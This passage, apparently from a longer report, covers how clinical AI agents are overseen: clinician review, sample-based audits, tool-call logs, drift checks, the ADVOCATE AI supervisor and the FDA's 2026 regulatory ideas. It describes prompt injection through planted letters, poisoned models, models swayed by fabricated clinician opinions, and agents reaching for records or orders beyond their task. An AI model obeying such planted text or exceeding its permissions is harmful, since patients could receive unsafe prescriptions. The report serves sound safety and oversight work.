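Review works best when the clinician and the AI make different mistakes. However, Seugling reports that a recent paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out.

Experiments on AI models support part of that argument. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 model variants on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Adding an expert clinician's reasoning improved the results of all 21. The researchers then removed the final diagnosis from that reasoning and replaced the recommended next steps with poor ones, which a medical student had drafted and a clinician had reviewed. This misleading version worsened the results of 14 variants.

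*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), by researchers at Oxford and Stanford, reports that a plausible but fabricated opinion attributed to a clinician could lead a model to abandon a correct decision. Models also gave more weight to a physician who merely claimed a better track record.

The effect on safety can be large. Suppose that a doctor is wrong in 10% of cases and an AI is also wrong in 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases:

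0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Now suppose that the AI adopts the doctor's wrong answer half the time and otherwise makes errors at its usual rate:

0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 5.5%

The pair would miss more than five times as many cases, although neither has become less accurate alone. In the refill example, doctors and the assistant could influence each other, because the assistant reads what doctors have written in the chart and a doctor then reads the assistant's explanation before signing.

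### When review helps

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which experienced primary care physicians deferred to wrong AI advice less than medical students did. Experts can check the AI's explanation against what they already know, while beginners may treat it as further evidence for the advice. Seeing the AI's answer first also increased deference.

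This is hard to reconcile with the lack of any clear benefit from experience in neurocritical care. The type of error may explain the difference. Experience could help a doctor recognise an isolated mistake but help less when a model keeps steering the conversation.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments. Software could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and the two sets showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment.

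The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content. It does suggest that doctors did not copy it wholesale, but the comparison might miss a few doctors accepting a few wrong suggestions. The trial also did not plant errors to see who would catch them.

Some doctors expect human review to become a disadvantage. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that doctors who correct an AI are likely to make its performance worse where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone. A doctor who overrules a more accurate AI will often be wrong. But average accuracy on ordinary cases does not settle who should watch for a planted instruction, a missing letter or a faulty update. The agent may perform much worse than usual in those cases, and someone needs a way to detect that.

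### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check the agent's conclusion, not just read it. Ashoo divides this work into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain the information attributed to them, checking that the AI's interpretation of them is correct, and deciding whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The later steps take the longest. Reviewing 100 renewals takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds each but five hours at three minutes each, which may use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

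*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people tend to defer more to an answer when it is harder to check. Adding an explanation does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer. A clinic should therefore make answers easier to check before it asks the AI to explain more.

The easiest way to do this is to show the reviewer the source record. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* warns that even experienced readers can be misled by false features in an AI-generated scan if they have no reference image. A clinician who sees only an AI's summary of a chart is in a similar position. In the refill example, the clinician could see the latest potassium result and any letters received since the last renewal, taken directly from the record, before opening the assistant's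 recommendation.

Showing a clinician the record does not help if the right decision is unclear. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) presented physicians with difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI advice, they chose what an expert panel considered the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). The study's AI model gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases. In such cases, adding a second clinician may be a better safeguard than giving the first more time.

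Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and the law may make them reluctant to use it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case, more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

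Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they learned how often the AI was wrong. The researchers also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. Their cases involved doctors who dismissed a correct warning, so they are weak evidence about doctors who refuse to sign an unsafe prescription. Still, a doctor who expects blame for disagreeing may order an unnecessary scan or accept a doubtful recommendation. Hospitals can reduce that pressure by recording the reason for each refusal and not judging reviewers on how often they agree with the agent. The high agreement between physicians and the AI in Utah would be more informative if we knew how easily those physicians could disagree.

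### Checking a sample

Once an agent handles thousands of cases, clinicians may review only some of them. If each case has a 10% chance of selection, the chance that a review includes at least one of *k* bad cases is:

1 − 0.9^*k*

Each bad case has a 90% chance of not being selected, so the chance of missing all *k* is 0.9^*k*. With 7 bad cases, the chance of selecting at least one is about 52%, and with 22 it is about 90%. On average, a fault that affects one patient at a time will affect nine patients before one is selected.

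Selecting a bad case is only useful if the reviewer recognises it. If reviewers recognise a share *d* of the bad cases they see, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.1 × *d*)^*k*

| Bad cases | Reviewer recognises every one | Reviewer recognises half | Reviewer recognises 15.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52% | 30% | 11% |
| 22 | 90% | 68% | 30% |
| 45 | 99% | 90% | 51% |

The last column uses the detection rate of the junior clinicians in the *npj Digital Medicine* study. This is deliberately pessimistic, since experienced reviewers with the full record should do better. But it shows why a clinic may gain more from improving its reviews than from doing more of them. If reviewers recognise half the bad cases, teaching them to recognise all of them helps as much as doubling the sample.

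If a random check of 100 out of 1,000 renewals finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, or roughly 36 bad renewals. Random checks are good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare, severe ones.

A clinic has a better chance of catching serious errors if it reviews dangerous cases more often. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners and that staff have time for 100 reviews. They could check all 50, plus 50 chosen at random from the remaining 950. Every error with a blood thinner would then reach a reviewer, while the chance for any other error would fall from 10% to about 5%. The clinic still needs the random sample because it can't know in advance where every fault will appear.

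The right sample size for review is unsettled. The nuclear medicine report calls choosing one a key challenge, because physicians can't practically review every AI-generated case. The 5% to 10% sample in the last phase of Doctronic's agreement with Utah will detect widespread problems if the volume is large, but it gives an individual patient little protection.

### Logs and alerts

A hospital needs to log every tool call an agent makes, and the task the agent was doing at the time, to find silent access or harmful calls made before the agent refused a request.

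| What the log records | In the refill example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The task and who requested it | A lisinopril renewal, requested through the portal | Tool calls with no request behind them |
| The patient and the parts of the record opened | Medicines, letters and blood tests | Old counselling notes opened without need |
| What the agent sent to each tool | Two drug names sent to the interaction service | The patient's name sent outside the clinic |
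| Calls that the software blocked | An attempt to order a potassium test | Repeated attempts to exceed the agent's permissions |
| The versions of the model, instructions and tools | The version in use that morning | Which patients a faulty update affected |
| The person who approved the result, and when | The clinician's signature | Approvals too fast to have involved a real check |

The clinic's own software should log the task behind each call the agent makes, because a planted instruction can make the agent give a false purpose. The log should be stored where the agent can't change it. It will contain patient information, so the clinic has to restrict who can read it.

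Software can search the log for unusual access and alert staff. This may be easier with an agent than with a doctor, whose work varies more. A refill assistant normally opens one patient's chart for each request, so a second chart is a reason for an alert. The alert threshold still matters, because if the assistant handles 1,000 requests a day and 1% of normal requests trigger an alert, staff will receive about ten false alarms daily.

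Alerts on single requests will not detect a pattern spread across many patients. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models on the same cases and investigating any disagreements. This could expose one corrupted model, but probably not a false letter that all the models read.

Even the best log is incomplete when unapproved agents are in use. Bettelheim reports that in the Imprivata survey, 88% of respondents expected agents to do clinical and administrative work with at least some autonomy, and some executives said they were struggling to make their oversight keep pace.

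### Checks after an update

An agent's behaviour can change even when nobody at the clinic has altered the agent. The vendor may replace the model or edit its instructions, or a hospital may change the format of the letters it sends to the clinic. Engineers use the term "drift" for a change in performance, whether gradual or sudden.

The basic check is to rerun a fixed set of past cases with known good answers after every update. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe such a method for AI-drafted clinical notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The method compares error rates before and after a change. They found a 1.47% rate of invented content and a 3.45% rate of omissions.

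Low error rates make drift hard to detect. Suppose an update doubles the rate of invented statements from 1.5% to 3%. In 100 checked statements, the expected number of errors rises from 1.5 to 3, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 1,000 statements, it rises from 15 to 30. If the rate had stayed at 1.5%, the count would usually fall between about 7 and 23, so 30 would be a clear warning.

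Running the same cases through the old and new versions reduces the work of checking an update. If the two versions give the same answer in 960 of 1,000 cases, staff can concentrate on the 40 that differ. The comparison shows what the update changed, but not the mistakes that both versions make. The clinic also needs to repeat the tests of its tool limits and privacy rules, since a new version may give better medical advice and still request records it does not need.

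A fixed set of cases goes out of date as drugs, guidelines and patients change. It may also leak into a model's training data. Adding recent cases from the random sample keeps the set useful, as long as the clinic retains enough old cases for comparison.

### A second AI as supervisor

A second AI can check every case, which human reviewers can't do at scale. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested an agent called OpenManus on simulated patients and used a separate model, Llama 4, to block statements the agent had invented, such as a patient's answer or a test result.

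| Version of the agent | Invented statements | Blocked | Simulated cases in which unblocked statements affected the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 728 | 532 (73%) | 69.6% |
| With medical assistance | 512 | 399 (78%) | 43.5% |
| With medical assistance and tools | 461 | 367 (80%) | 36.0% |

Even with the best version, invented statements still affected the diagnosis in more than a third of the cases, so the researchers' description of the problem as effectively mitigated is generous. The second model blocked most of the errors, but the agent made two to three per case, so at least one often got through. Better design of the agent also helped by reducing the number of errors the second model had to catch.

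Words that mislead the agent can also mislead the model that supervises it, as with the gates in the identifier tests. A persuasive but wrong argument in the agent's reasoning may sway the supervisor, as fabricated clinicians' opinions swayed the models in the Oxford and Stanford experiments. A supervisor is more independent if it gets important facts, such as laboratory results, directly from their source.

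#### ADVOCATE

The most ambitious attempt to build such a supervisor is ADVOCATE, a US government programme for heart disease. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, announced it on 13 January 2026 (American Hospital Association, 2026). Its agents are meant to book appointments, give advice on diet and exercise, and write and change prescriptions. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page, a separate AI "overseer" will monitor these agents after they enter clinical practice.

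According to its award announcement, ARPA-H has now chosen the teams for a four-year programme costing $62.7 million, with up to $33.7 million in the first year. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, are each developing an agent for patients with heart failure. Updoc's design separates conversation from clinical authority, so every action the agent proposes must be validated against a set of rules written by clinicians before the agent carries it out.

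Stanford University is building the supervisor, which has three stages. The first filters for outliers, the second screens with fixed rules, and the third is an AI agent that researches and audits the doubtful advice in depth. The stages run in order of how much computing they use, from least to most, which should make it practical to watch many conversations. For each claim it checks, the system gives a rationale that people can inspect.

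This design depends heavily on its cheapest stage. If each stage examines only what the previous one passes on, and each correctly passes on or flags 90% of unsafe advice, the complete system will catch about 73% of it:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

The figures are invented, but the problem is real for advice that looks ordinary. An omitted blood test may not be an outlier, so the auditing stage might never examine it. The rationales will help people investigate an alert, but an AI model writes those too, and a convincing rationale doesn't prove that the supervisor was right.

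ADVOCATE has some good safeguards against self-evaluation. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate technical performance and clinical outcomes. Duke University will test the agents across five health systems and rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans to deploy them across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, using randomised trials and shadow mode, in which an agent runs alongside normal care without affecting it.

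The programme manager, cardiologist Haider Warraich, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the patient-facing agents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. The supervisor is supposed to work for any disease, and Warraich would like it to be open source, though the programme does not require it. ARPA-H plans to drop some teams after a year. Three teams are building agents but only one is building the supervisor, so ARPA-H will have no other supervisor to compare it with or fall back on.

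The patient-facing teams have 24 months from the award to submit an application to the US Food and Drug Administration, so ADVOCATE is still in development. No results from the supervisor in patient care appear to be public yet, and hospitals that use agents now can't rely on it.

### When something goes wrong

Suppose an update stops the refill assistant from reading letters from other hospitals. A pharmacist notices that a clinician has signed a lisinopril renewal, drafted by the assistant, for a patient who has just started spironolactone.

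Someone on duty must be able to switch off the assistant's account without waiting for the vendor or a committee. Staff then have to handle refill requests themselves, or patients may run out of medicine. A partial stop may be enough. For example, the clinic could remove the assistant's tool for drafting renewals but let it keep passing messages to staff.

Staff next need to find the other patients. They can use the log to list every renewal since the update, and the record system to see which of those patients had a new letter. If there were 400 renewals and 30 of the patients had new letters, staff should check those 30 first. They also need to save the log and the faulty version's settings before the vendor repairs the system, because the repair could destroy the evidence of what happened.

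To correct the record, staff have to cancel orders that have not reached a patient, phone pharmacies about those that have, and contact anyone who may already have taken the medicine. They should mark the assistant's wrong notes as corrected but keep the originals, so that later readers can understand earlier decisions. They also have to look for copies in other notes, in summaries sent to other hospitals and in the assistant's memory.

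How soon people should be told depends on what they can do with the information. The patient taking both drugs needs a call the same day, since she may need a blood test. Other clinicians who use the assistant should be told at once that it is unreliable, even if nobody yet knows why. The vendor needs to know quickly because other clinics may have received the same update. The law may require further reports, but a patient in immediate danger can't wait for a legal deadline.

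Recent reporting practice is uneven. Nolla Health must tell Utah about severe harm within 24 hours, whereas the Ontario hospital took 85 days to write to its patients and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia.

Ordinary hospital reporting channels may not suit these events. A wrong prescription would normally go to the patient safety team, a disclosure to the privacy office and a planted instruction to IT security. One fault in an agent can cause all three, and each team may see only part of the pattern. The Australian government's review of the Medicare incident found a similar weakness in procedures built for malicious attacks. There is little published evidence on how well hospitals' own channels handle events involving AI agents.

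A hospital could start by adding questions to its existing incident form about whether an AI agent was involved, which version it was, what it read and what it did. The form should also cover near misses, but a clinician who corrects a bad draft in a few seconds has little reason to fill in a long form. A button to reject the draft and give a brief reason would collect more of these reports. If ten clinicians reject prescription renewals in one week because the assistant overlooked a letter, the clinic can stop the assistant before a pharmacist has to find the error.

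## What evidence should come before deployment?

Monitoring finds faults only after an agent starts working with real patients, so a clinic needs evidence beforehand that the agent is safe enough to deploy. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a claim specific enough to prove wrong.

A safety claim should be specific enough to test. "The refill assistant is safe" is too vague. A better claim would be that this version of the assistant, with these tools, can safely draft lisinopril renewals at the existing dose for adults at this clinic if a clinician signs each one. If the vendor replaces the model or the clinic stops requiring the signature, the claim changes and the old evidence may no longer support it. People outside the project also need to see the evidence, because the team that built the agent is badly placed to find gaps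 in its own argument.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises renewals that should wait | Past requests with known outcomes, including new drug interactions | A high score on a medical exam |
| It resists instructions planted in letters | Attacks by testers who adapt to this product | A low success rate for an old, fixed set of attacks |
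| It can't change the dose | Attempts to change it through every tool the agent has | The model's refusal when a tester asks it to |
| It reads only what the task needs | A log of its tool calls | Answers that contain no identifiers |
| The clinician catches bad drafts | A trial with planted errors | A policy that requires a signature |

### Exam scores and averages

Medical exams test whether a model can reach the right answer from true information. An attack supplies false information or a false instruction, so a model can do well on exams and still do badly under attack. The poisoned versions of GPT-4o described earlier mostly scored about as well on medical questions as the clean ones. In the simulated workplace, two agents did equally well on ordinary medical tasks, but one was far easier to attack.

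Another weakness of average accuracy is that it counts every case equally. Suppose an assistant handles 990 of 1,000 test requests correctly. Its accuracy is 99% whether the ten failures are unrelated or all involve patients whose new drug appears only in a letter. In the second case, the assistant will fail nearly every such patient, and an attacker who discovers the pattern can trigger the failure at will.

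### The rule of three

A clinic might instead count serious events in a trial. If there are none, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the true rate. When the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no events in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

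*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Cases with no serious event | 95% upper bound | Serious events this would allow in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Under Doctronic's original terms in Utah, the first phase covered 250 cases and the first two phases together covered 1,250. A single serious event among 1,250 cases would raise the upper bound to about 0.38%. The 3.6% limit given earlier for 100 clean checks comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter.

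These bounds hold only if the trial resembles later use and reviewers recognise every serious event. If they notice only half, the bound after 1,250 cases doubles to 0.48%. The bound is also much weaker for small groups of patients. If 20 of the 1,250 took a blood thinner and none had a recorded serious event, the rate among such patients could still be as high as about 14%.

#### Why attacks are different

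The rule assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the trial cases. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the input. Suppose one message in 100,000 would make the assistant approve an unsafe renewal. A trial of 1,250 ordinary messages would have about a 1% chance of including one. An attacker who found such a message could send it every day, and it might work every time.

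A trial in which nobody attacks the agent provides no data on how it responds to attack, however many patients take part. Adding a fixed set of attacks helps, but the resulting bound covers only similar attacks. For example, the findings check by Sakib and colleagues let through several times as many attacks once the attacker could revise the planted text.

### Independent red teaming

Red teaming is authorised or independent testing that tries to make a system fail. It tests resistance to deliberate attacks better than a trial does, because the testers search for weak points as an attacker would. One successful attack is enough to reveal a weakness, which the developer can then fix before the testers try again.

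A red team that finds nothing provides weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw. The system may be secure, or the testers may have lacked the time, skill or access to break it. Mindgard, for example, tested only Doctronic's public chatbot, not the Utah version. A red-team report is therefore most useful when it states which version the testers attacked, what they could change, how many attempts they made and whether they adapted to the defences. It should also disclose who paid them.

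Few clinics have staff who can do this work. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) tested whether AI agents could take over part of it. Each agent received a trained clinical prediction model, patient data and a written audit procedure. It had to write the test software itself and report a combined security score within 40 steps.

The procedure measured how well the prediction model withstood two kinds of small change to its input, whether an outsider could tell which patients were in its training data, and whether its predicted risks matched actual outcomes. Six versions of the task covered breast cancer diagnosis and deaths in intensive care. Three agents each attempted every version three times, for a total of 54 runs.

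| Agent | Correct audits | Total cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o's failures included stopping before it wrote the report, submitting an empty file and combining the partial scores incorrectly. The last is the most worrying because a hospital would receive a finished report with a wrong score. Newer agents would probably do at least as well as the best two, but 18 successes out of 18 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

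The study supports using AI agents for routine audits, for example after each update, which cost well under a dollar a run with the two better agents. It does not show that they can replace a red team, because the agents followed a known procedure and did not have to discover weaknesses themselves. The models they audited predict a risk from patient data and have no tools, so the study did not cover prompt injection. Eniolade also took the weights in the security score from a companion paper without claiming that they are validated, so a score of 90 has no established meaning for patient safety.

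### The FDA's discussion paper

In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) outlined how regulators might combine these kinds of evidence. The paper is not guidance or policy, and it does not set out the evidence that the FDA will expect from companies. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers to use the approaches in the paper.

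Formal policy may be far off. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of inputs, but for a system that accepts free text, the FDA says the range of inputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", in a passage quoted by RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA compares the problem with training doctors, who qualify without facing every situation they will later meet. It is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for devices, with exam-style tests, followed by checks in realistic conditions and then reassessment in use.

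#### The risk grid

The amount of evidence would depend on both how independently a device's function acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The four levels of independence are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. Potential harm ranges from limited to severe.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, gives examples of how the axes interact. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke.

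According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that a conversation can begin with general information and become more directive as it continues. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive. The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients are less able to judge an answer.

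The grid applies to each function separately, so the refill assistant appears in several places on it. The FDA has not classified such an assistant, and the placements below are a judgement.

| What the assistant does | Independence | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the clinician the result of the interaction check | Gives information | Severe, if it misses the new spironolactone |
| Tells the patient whether her symptoms need urgent care | Directs action | Severe |
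| Drafts the renewal for a clinician to sign | Acts under supervision | Severe for this patient, limited for most |
| Writes the note, which nobody signs | Acts alone | Limited at first, but severe if the next renewal relies on a false statement |
| Sends the renewal to the pharmacy, if the clinic drops the signature | Acts alone | Severe for this patient, limited for most |

Dropping the signature would move the renewal from the third step of independence to the fourth. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* gives prescribing medication as an example of fully autonomous action. How much risk dropping the signature adds depends on how well clinicians were checking the drafts.

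The grid also leaves out how easily an outsider can influence a function. An assistant that reads letters from other hospitals and one that reads only the clinic's own medicines list could fall in the same place on the grid, although the first is easier to attack. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the usual rating of a device's risk by the probability and severity of harm, with independence used in place of probability. That substitution is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can make harm more probable without making the agent more independent.

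#### Ten things to test

Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might have companies test before launch, depending on a device's use and risk. The tenth element applies only to agents.

| Element | What the test would examine | In the refill example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Escalating too little, too much or too late | The patient's legs are weak and her heart is fluttering |
| Keeping within scope | Prompt injection, emotional pressure and drift in long conversations, but also needless refusals | A letter contains an instruction to double the dose |
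| Admitting uncertainty | False confidence when information is disputed or old | The chart has no recent potassium result |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, interactions and patients with special needs | Lisinopril with spironolactone |
| Gathering information | Missing questions and conclusions reached too early | Whether another clinic has changed her medicines |
| Calculation | Doses, units and implausible values | A potassium result with a misplaced decimal point |
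| Communication | Plain language, empathy and the risk of excessive trust | Explaining why her refill has to wait |
| Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | The same request in different words |
| Performance across groups | Dialects, accents, literacy and demographic groups | A patient who writes little English |
| Acting as an agent | Safe planning, noticing tool errors and human checkpoints before irreversible actions | The interaction service fails, or the renewal is ready for the pharmacy |

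Testing for prompt injection and needless refusals together is sensible, because an agent that refused everything would pass a test for prompt injection alone. But the result, like a published attack success rate, would mean little without a description of the attacker.

The last element needs a definition of "irreversible" that covers disclosures as well as orders. A checkpoint placed only before the pharmacy would miss the disclosure of the patient's name to the interaction service.

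The FDA wants to test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not the underlying model alone. This matches the finding that the same model can be much easier to attack in one framework than in another. The agency also notes that public tests can leak into a model's training data. According to the law firm WSGR, it asks whether independent organisations could hold secret test sets or run part of the assessment.

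The graders, whether people or AI, should be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Independence may not be enough for an AI grader, since some of the AI judges in the MPIB benchmark disagreed sharply about severe harm. A company would also need to show that its AI grader agrees with doctors.

A more basic problem, Lenz argues, is that the FDA does not discuss how companies should set the requirements that determine pass marks. Without those requirements, a company could test all ten elements thoroughly and still not know whether its device had passed.

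#### From past records to patients

Companies would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigour and patient contact, and does not think every device needs the fifth.

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the company runs the device on past patient data. For the refill assistant, these could be last year's requests.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the device handles live requests, but nobody caring for the patients sees its output.
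3. **Standardised patients:** trained actors play patients.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases.
5. **Prospective study:** the company follows patients whose care involves the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The most rigorous way to test ordinary care may not be the most informative way to test attacks, because nearly all the patients in past records or a prospective study will be honest. An actor can pose as a patient and falsely claim that the heart clinic has checked her potassium, which puts no real patient at risk. Testers can also put the false claim in a letter and see how a copy of the system with artificial records handles it.

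The choice of comparison also affects the result. The FDA suggests comparing a device with an agreed correct answer, a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. It also asks whether companies should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a delayed appointment or no care. That comparison could favour an imperfect refill assistant in a county with few doctors. The FDA notes that tests of a device supervised by a clinician may need to cover the clinician and the AI together.

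#### Less evidence before, more after?

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device reaches patients if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring:

- repeating the original tests on a schedule and after changes to the model or system;
- having independent clinicians review samples of real cases;
- watching for drift as patients, data or the model change.

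It also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work, and how anyone should test the supervisors.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The first argument is sound, particularly for software whose model may change several times a year. But Innolitics is paid by companies that would save money under the change.

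The argument against launching with less evidence and relying on monitoring is that patients are exposed to a more uncertain risk until monitoring finds the problem. Suppose a renewal agent could launch after 250 cases without a serious event instead of 1,250. The upper bound on the rate of serious events would be 1.2% instead of 0.24%, so there could be as many as 120 in the first 10,000 renewals rather than 24. If there were 120 and clinicians reviewed a random 10% of renewals, they would see only about 12 of them.

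The trade therefore makes most sense for faults that are frequent, easy to see and correctable, such as clumsy wording or too many referrals to a doctor. It makes little sense for resistance to attack, because an attacker may wait until the agent has many users, and software that monitors for drift may not flag a single well-made false letter. Testing permissions and planted instructions before launch is also quick compared with a clinical study, so postponing it would save little time.

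Lenz doubts that the FDA would follow through. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed later data to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the FDA may need new powers to carry out some of the monitoring proposals.

The FDA also has little experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a product from Updoc, one of the ADVOCATE companies, in December 2025. Both reports may be right if the product was not yet on sale. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational AI built around a fixed clinical protocol and supervised by a clinician, so it is much more limited than an agent that plans its own steps.

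#### When another company supplies the model

Many device makers use an AI developer's model, which the developer can change without asking them. The FDA asks how a device maker should detect such changes and respond to them. It also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the AI developer would confidentially give the agency information about the model's training, safeguards and known failures in healthcare, and commit to announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications.

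The file would save each company from having to seek information that only the developer has, but the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose it. Even a complete file would not replace tests of the finished agent, because it would not cover the clinic's tools, letters and permissions.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters disagreed mainly about who should produce the evidence, how much should come before launch and how precisely the FDA should define the risk categories.

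The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, supports the two-axis idea but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products to avoid a category instead of reducing risk. It also opposes treating patient-facing functions as riskier by default, because a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment differs from one that recommends changing a dose today.

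That distinction is fair. The Chamber also wants the assessment to count any qualified person who reviews an output before it affects care. Such a reviewer should count only to the extent that the company has shown, in tests with planted errors, that people in that role catch mistakes.

The Chamber would replace broad claims of "competency" with tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate. Such tests fit assurance for a stated use better than the comparison with a doctor's licence does. A licensed doctor brings general judgement to unfamiliar situations, and test scores give less reason to expect that of an agent. The tests would still need to include requests outside the stated task, since many attackers try to draw an agent beyond it.

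Clinicians' groups have focused on who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

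Some evidence has to come from the clinic, even if the developer carries most of the responsibility. Developers can test a model far more thoroughly than a clinic can, but they don't know which letters a particular clinic imports or what its general account permits. No test by the developer would have covered the account settings that let the refill assistant order a blood test.

The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before launch and strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to Targeted News Service. In an earlier consultation, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements and favoured existing quality rules, MedTech Dive reported. If companies won a lighter review before launch and also kept monitoring flexible, patients would get less assurance at both stages.

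Patients also commented (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*), but companies and professional bodies have published more detailed positions. Ruttenberg, a neuroscientist and autism advocate outside those groups, objects in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA never mentions neurodivergent users. This omission could matter for safety. An agent that has learned how most people describe pain or distress may fail to escalate when an autistic patient describes it differently, and the failure would not show up in an average score.

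### What accreditors and coalitions expect

Accreditors also inspect most US hospitals against standards for safety and quality. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. This voluntary guidance covers seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

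These areas help a hospital decide who approves an agent, who watches it and where staff report problems. They would have been relevant to the Ontario hospital's breach. But the guidance applies to healthcare AI in general and sets no pass mark for resistance to prompt injection. A hospital could have a committee, a policy and a training course and still deploy an agent without testing it against attacks.

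Small hospitals would benefit most from sharing technical testing. An independent laboratory could test a widely used refill agent once and give the results to every hospital that buys it. Each hospital would then need to check only what differs locally, such as which records the agent's account can open, which orders it can place and who receives urgent messages at night.

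## Which laws and regulators apply?

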